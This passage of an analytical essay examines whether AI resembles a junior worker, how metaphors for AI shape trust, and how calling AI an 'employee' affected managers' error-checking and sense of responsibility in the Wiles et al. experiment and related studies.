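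Even if AI caused the American decline, it wouldn't follow that AI resembles a junior worker. An employer who wants to spend less can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone, and a hiring freeze affects young people first whatever the reason for it. Employers may also be holding back because they expect AI to do the work soon. Or a senior programmer with AI may finish the work for which she once needed two assistants, just as spreadsheets reduced the need for bookkeeping clerks, though nobody thought of a spreadsheet as a junior clerk.

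Brynjolfsson and co-authors suggest another reason. Recent graduates mostly bring knowledge from books, which models have absorbed from text, while experienced workers also have know-how that nobody has written down. On this account, AI competes with juniors because the two know similar things. They do have a similar kind of knowledge, but a model has read far more than any graduate.

In some workplaces AI has acted more like the senior colleague. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. *Generative AI at Work* (2023) reports that workers with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly gained. The developers had trained the assistant on past conversations, so it could pass on the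 habits of the best workers. New staff who had used it for two months did as well as staff who had worked for six months without it. A randomised study of 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company similarly found that those with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for the less experienced.

Future payroll data could help decide between these accounts. If AI is like a junior who will be promoted, the decline should reach workers in their late twenties, and then their thirties, as models improve. If AI mainly competes with book knowledge, the decline should stay among young workers even if benchmark scores keep rising. If the decline comes from a hiring freeze with some other cause, the freeze should end when that cause does, and the missing juniors would leave a shortage of experienced staff a few years later. The August 2026 update found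 no widespread displacement, which so far favours the second and third accounts over the first.

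## Surveys and experiments on how analogies affect people

Employers may hire fewer juniors whatever they call the software, but the name could still affect how far people trust AI and how carefully they check it. A framing effect occurs when a description changes people's judgement or behaviour although the thing described is the same. Surveys can show which comparisons people favour, but to find out whether a comparison affects people, researchers have to vary the description and keep everything else constant.

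### What Americans compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, apart from four months lost to technical problems. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like" and gave a reason. The instructions said that accuracy didn't matter. After removing unusable answers, including some that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors.

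A program grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors that cover about 90% of the answers. Tool and brain each account for about 10%, search engine for 9% and child for 4%. Other groups include god, thief and "synthesizer", which contains comparisons to a chef combining ingredients. Because people were asked for a comparison, these shares don't measure how often they think of AI in these ways in everyday life.

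To measure how human each metaphor made AI seem, the researchers used a language model that predicts missing words. It estimates the probability *P* that "he", "she" or "it" would fill the place of "AI" in the sentence, and the score is

log [ (*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it) ].

For "AI is a teacher", the model compares the probabilities of "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher" with that of "It is a teacher". The sentences with human pronouns are more likely, so the score is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like. For warmth and competence, the researchers placed each metaphor on a scale between words of opposite meaning, such as friendly and unfriendly.

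This method can score thousands of answers consistently, but it measures the words people chose, not what they believe. Someone who calls AI a brain may think of it as very human, but the score probably counts that answer as non-human because "It is a brain" is the more natural sentence. Calling AI a thief probably counts as human, even if the person only means that companies trained it on other people's work without paying.

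Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. Their correlations with time were 0.80 and 0.62, so warmth rose unevenly. The reported significance levels seem to be based on 12 monthly averages, so the trends rest on few data points. Different people answered each month, so the data don't directly show whether anyone changed their mind. The products also changed. ChatGPT gained a spoken voice in September 2023, so people may have described AI as more human because it sounded more human.

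The metaphors and their scores also accounted for 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. God, brain and thief were the most informative individual metaphors, and people who chose thief trusted AI less.

We can't conclude that calling AI a thief lowers trust, because people who already distrust AI are more likely to use that word. Experience could also shape both trust and the choice of metaphor. An office worker who finds AI helpful every day may come to trust it and call it a friend, and would trust it just as much if nobody had asked for a metaphor. Differences between groups are another reason for caution. Women were more likely than men to describe AI in human terms, and human-like metaphors generally went with more trust, yet an earlier survey cited by Cheng and colleagues found that women trust AI less.

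### A beast, a virus and a toddler

Cheng and colleagues cite research on crime as evidence that metaphors can change behaviour without people noticing. In the best-known study, "Metaphors We Think With" (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city. Both versions of the report contained the same statistics, but one called crime a wild beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city. In the first experiment, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed stronger law enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Hardly anyone said the metaphor had influenced them.

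In 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers published four follow-up experiments that found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version of the report without either metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people for their preferences before they read anything. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and that the effect was still there once they allowed for this. An effect that depends so much on the details of the test is a weak basis for expecting the word "intern" to change how people think about AI.

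Pranav Khadpe and colleagues tested metaphors for a chatbot in "Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration" (2020). Their 260 participants did a task with what they believed was an AI assistant, but hidden human operators wrote the replies. The operators didn't know how the researchers had described the assistant to each participant. Some descriptions suggested low competence, such as a toddler's, and others suggested the competence of a skilled professional. Participants judged the assistant more favourably, and were keener to use it again, when its description suggested lower competence. In a separate study, people who hadn't yet tried the assistants were more drawn to those described as competent.

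People probably judged the assistant against what they had been led to expect. If so, an AI described as an "intern" will get better reviews than one described as a "PhD-level expert" for identical work, and users' impressions are poor evidence of which comparison fits. The experiment was run before ChatGPT, when most people expected little of a chatbot, so the size of the effect may be different now. It also measured satisfaction, which matters less at work than whether people notice mistakes.

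### An AI employee called ALEX-3

Companies that call AI a digital employee repeat the comparison every working day, which exposes people to it far more than a single phrase in a report on crime would. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, writes that the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human ones, then withdrew some of their "rights" after objections.

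In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied how common it is for leaders to present AI as an employee or teammate, and how this affects oversight. Wiles teaches at Boston University, and her co-authors work at the Boston Consulting Group's research institute. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers they surveyed, 31% said that their organisation's leaders present AI this way, and 23% said that AI agents appear on its organisation or workflow charts.

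The researchers use "AI employee" to mean an agent with a fixed role in the organisation. Their invented example, Heath Ledger, handles a finance department's invoices. It matches each invoice to an order, asks for missing documents and prepares a recommendation, but a human manager has to approve the payment. A tool that the manager operates may use the same technology. Some firms use both descriptions. Among managers whose firms put AI on a chart, 76% said their firm presents AI as a tool, and 51% said it presents AI as a teammate.

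About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. The draft dates the experiment to January 2025, but its public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), shows that it took place in January 2026. Managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Everyone in human resources reviewed the same job descriptions, and everyone in finance reviewed the same budgets. The researchers told a third of the managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, a third that the documents were drafted by ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that they were drafted by Alex, a human employee.

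The researchers scored the reviews by combining precision *P*, the share of flagged passages that really were errors, with recall *R*, the share of errors that the manager flagged:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

They also asked whether the manager wanted someone else to review the documents again. Almost everyone did when there was no penalty for asking, so a second version of the question used lottery tickets as an incentive. Managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

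The AI employee label had no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. Clear differences appear only among managers whose firms already list AI agents on a chart. Each cell in the table gives the result for managers who believed they had used an AI tool, followed by the change when the researchers credited the documents to ALEX-3.

| Outcome | All managers | Firm has no AI on its charts | Firm has AI on its charts |
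|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.48, −0.004 | 0.49, +0.015 | 0.44, −0.069 |
| Asked for another review with tickets at stake | 46%, +2.6 points | 45%, −3.1 points | 50%, +22.1 points |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 59%, −1.7 points | 62%, +0.5 points | 51%, −9.3 points |
| Responsibility managers gave the AI system | 14%, +3.2 points | 12%, +1.7 points | 19%, +8.4 points |

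The study is known for its 16% drop in error-catching, a fall of 0.069 from 0.44. Requests for further review rose by 22 percentage points from 50%, an increase of 44%. Measured by recall alone, managers at these firms caught about 37 of every 100 errors when they thought a tool had written the documents and about 30 when they thought ALEX-3 had.

### How much weight the result can bear

The comparison is based on few people. If 23% of the 813 managers came from firms with AI on their organisation chart, that is about 190, or some 60 for each label. The difference between the two kinds of firm is statistically significant at the usual 5% level for accuracy and requests for review, but only at the 10% level for responsibility. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers had decided in advance to split the managers by organisation chart. The researchers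 say they did so because "employee" will sound like empty talk to managers whose own firm doesn't use the word seriously.

Managers were not randomly assigned to firms with AI on the chart, and those firms tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues repeated the analysis for large firms, for technology firms and for managers who use AI every day, and none of these groups showed the same pattern, but some other difference could still be responsible. Managers at firms with AI on a chart were also twice as likely to say that their firm discourages the use of AI (18% against 9%), which suggests that some of these firms send conflicting messages or that some respondents ticked boxes indiscriminately.

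The descriptions also differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. Managers might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than a system that had been on the team for six months, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the job title from the effects of these other details.

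About a quarter of the tool group later misremembered who had drafted the documents, compared with roughly one in nine of the AI employee group. These errors would tend to hide real differences, so the null average result makes a large effect of labels at ordinary firms unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

The rise in requests for another review is less damaging than it sounds. Most managers caught fewer than half the errors, so asking for help was usually the right decision, and the lottery rewarded it. Suppose that a manager catches a share *R* of the errors, that a proportion *q* of managers ask for another review, and that the second reviewer catches a share *s* of what is left. The share of errors caught in the end is

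*R* + *q*(1 − *R*)*s*.

If the second reviewer is about as good as a manager in the tool group, *s* is 0.37. For documents credited to a tool, *R* is 0.37 and *q* is 0.50, so the two reviews together catch 49% of mistakes. For documents credited to ALEX-3, *R* is 0.30 and *q* is 0.72, and the total is again 49%. On these assumptions, the ALEX-3 label wouldn't let more mistakes through, but it would lead to 44% more second reviews. The result would be worse if the second reviewer also felt less responsible for the work, but the experiment didn't include the second review.

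It is more worrying that managers missed so many errors under every label. Even the tool group as a whole caught only 41% of the planted errors, with 20 minutes for five documents, so changing the label from "employee" back to "tool" would leave most of the mistakes in place.

### How press accounts dropped the condition

Several accounts reported the 16% drop correctly. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* explains that the label had little effect on most managers but a considerable effect on the 23% with AI on the org chart. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an MIT article, gives the same explanation but implies that all 1,261 managers reviewed the documents.

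Others left out the condition, including the consultants who helped run the study. BCG's summary of an article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, says that when AI was framed as an employee, managers identified 18% fewer errors, individual accountability fell by 9 percentage points, and accountability attributed to the AI rose by 8. The accountability figures match the March draft's results for managers with AI on the chart. Across all managers, the shifts were under 2 points and about 3 points, and neither was significant at the usual threshold.

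Rogelberg likewise reports, without qualification, that people who thought an AI employee had written the document found fewer errors. She also says they were more worried about losing their jobs to AI, but the March draft finds no such effect in the experiment. It does find in the earlier survey that managers whose leaders speak of AI as a teammate worry more about their jobs, but this is a correlation, like the link between "thief" and distrust.

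A *New York Times* article that appeared in Spanish as Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment involving dozens of companies with AI employees, which makes the minority of managers at such companies sound like the whole sample. Coverage of the MIT task tests similarly replaced a more limited finding with a vivid line about a "disenchanted intern." The mistake in the *Times* article matters more, because a manager at a firm that has never put AI on its organizational chart could wrongly conclude that the word "employee" will make her staff careless.

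Later versions of the paper seem to have kept the main result. HCAMag gives the 16% figure for a version published in July 2026 under the subtitle "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". A Japanese ITmedia report, *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？* ("Do people check documents by an 'AI employee' less strictly than a human's?"), describes a version in which the fall is 17% and there is still no significant effect across all managers. According to the report, the researchers call the pattern the "hot potato effect", after the children's game in which players quickly pass on an object to avoid being left with it.

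### Who answers for an AI's mistakes

The last of the seven assumptions behind the junior-worker analogy is that the worker is accountable for its work. A firm can discipline, retrain or dismiss a human employee, but these measures don't work on software. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that the firm wasn't going to give the AI a low performance review or withhold its bonus, but that a mistake was still "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In another interview, quoted by Krass, a manager described how people at the firm talk about an agent named Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The researchers call this an accountability wedge, a gap between the party people hold responsible and the people who can face consequences.

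A human intern's mistake leaves no such gap, because both the intern and the supervisor can be held accountable. That may explain why managers with AI on the organization chart didn't treat ALEX-3 just like a human subordinate. Wiles and colleagues conclude that AI employees occupy a "hybrid position", in which managers see them as neither tools nor human staff.

Another set of experiments seems to point the other way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a two-member team that processes bank loans and has done something wrong, such as rejecting applicants from a protected group. The story doesn't show which member caused it. In some versions both members are human, and in others one is an AI system. People rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they themselves or the human in the story were.

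| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Their own | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Another person's | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| 2, minor harm | 602 in both versions | Another person's | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 296 | Their own | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4, own role | 601 in both versions | Their own | 45.3 | 55.6 |
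| 4, observer | 601 in both versions | Another person's | 55.1 | 64.1 |

In every comparison, people held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI. They did so even when judging themselves, although people usually look for someone else to blame. The researchers traced the effect to autonomy. People saw the AI as working within limits set by others, so they saw the human as the one who could have acted differently. Measures of whether the AI seemed to have a mind or threatened people's sense of their own worth didn't explain the result.

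All four studies used imagined bank loans, and the researchers didn't register their plans in advance. Participants moved a slider after reading about an invented scandal, with no job at risk. Still, the effect appeared four times, in both the actor's and the observer's role, so it is hard to dismiss as chance.

The results of Nyilasy and colleagues conflict with those of Wiles and colleagues partly because the two teams made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues found the 9-point drop in managers' own responsibility by comparing an AI employee with an AI tool. People using a tool have no one else to blame, so almost any colleague, human or artificial, will take some of the responsibility away.

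The March draft also allows the comparison that Nyilasy and colleagues made. At firms without AI on a chart, managers gave themselves about 4 points more responsibility when the drafter was an AI employee than when it was a human one. The direction fits the loan studies, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The points that managers had given to their team when Alex was human went mostly to the AI system when the drafter was ALEX-3. At firms with AI on a chart, managers gave themselves about 6 points less with the AI employee than with the human. The results therefore conflict with the loan studies only among managers who already work alongside AI "employees".

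Autonomy could explain that difference as well. If people take on more responsibility because they see AI as a constrained helper, then a job title, a list of duties and a place on the organization chart may make the AI look less constrained and leave the manager feeling less responsible. Wiles and colleagues didn't ask managers how autonomous ALEX-3 seemed, so this is a guess. Repeating the loan studies with people from both kinds of firm and measuring perceived autonomy in each group could test it.

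The two teams also studied decisions made at different times. In one study, people were deciding who was to blame for a loan scandal that had already happened, while in the other, the managers with the budgets were still deciding how hard to look for errors. Someone can check carelessly before a mistake comes to light and feel guilty afterwards, so both findings could be true of the same person.

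Many firms haven't settled who should answer for a serious AI mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton School survey that put the question to more than 1,000 business leaders. Roughly 25% each chose the person using the AI, that person's boss and the firm's risk team. About 10% chose the supplier, and a similar proportion didn't know. The article also gives an example of how fast a mistake can spread. An employee of an American retailer used AI to automate emails to customers, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The example comes from an executive at a company that sells software for monitoring employees.

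Management writers disagree about whether to treat AI agents like employees, but less than their titles suggest. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents less like new technology and more like employees, with defined roles, regular evaluation and people who remain responsible for oversight. The article by Kropp and colleagues, also in *Harvard Business Review*, has a title with the opposite advice. However, Kropp told Rogelberg that firms may name their AI systems and put them on the organisation chart, provided they manage the change in behaviour. Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should have a human owner who answers for what it does.

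The experiment didn't test that remedy, but a fourth group of managers could read that ALEX-3 is an AI employee and that any error left in its documents will count against them personally. If managers at firms with AI on the organization chart then caught as many errors as they did when ALEX-3 was called a tool, firms could keep calling it an employee and change who answers for its work. If they still caught fewer, naming an owner would not be enough, because the comparison with an employee would itself be making managers miss errors.
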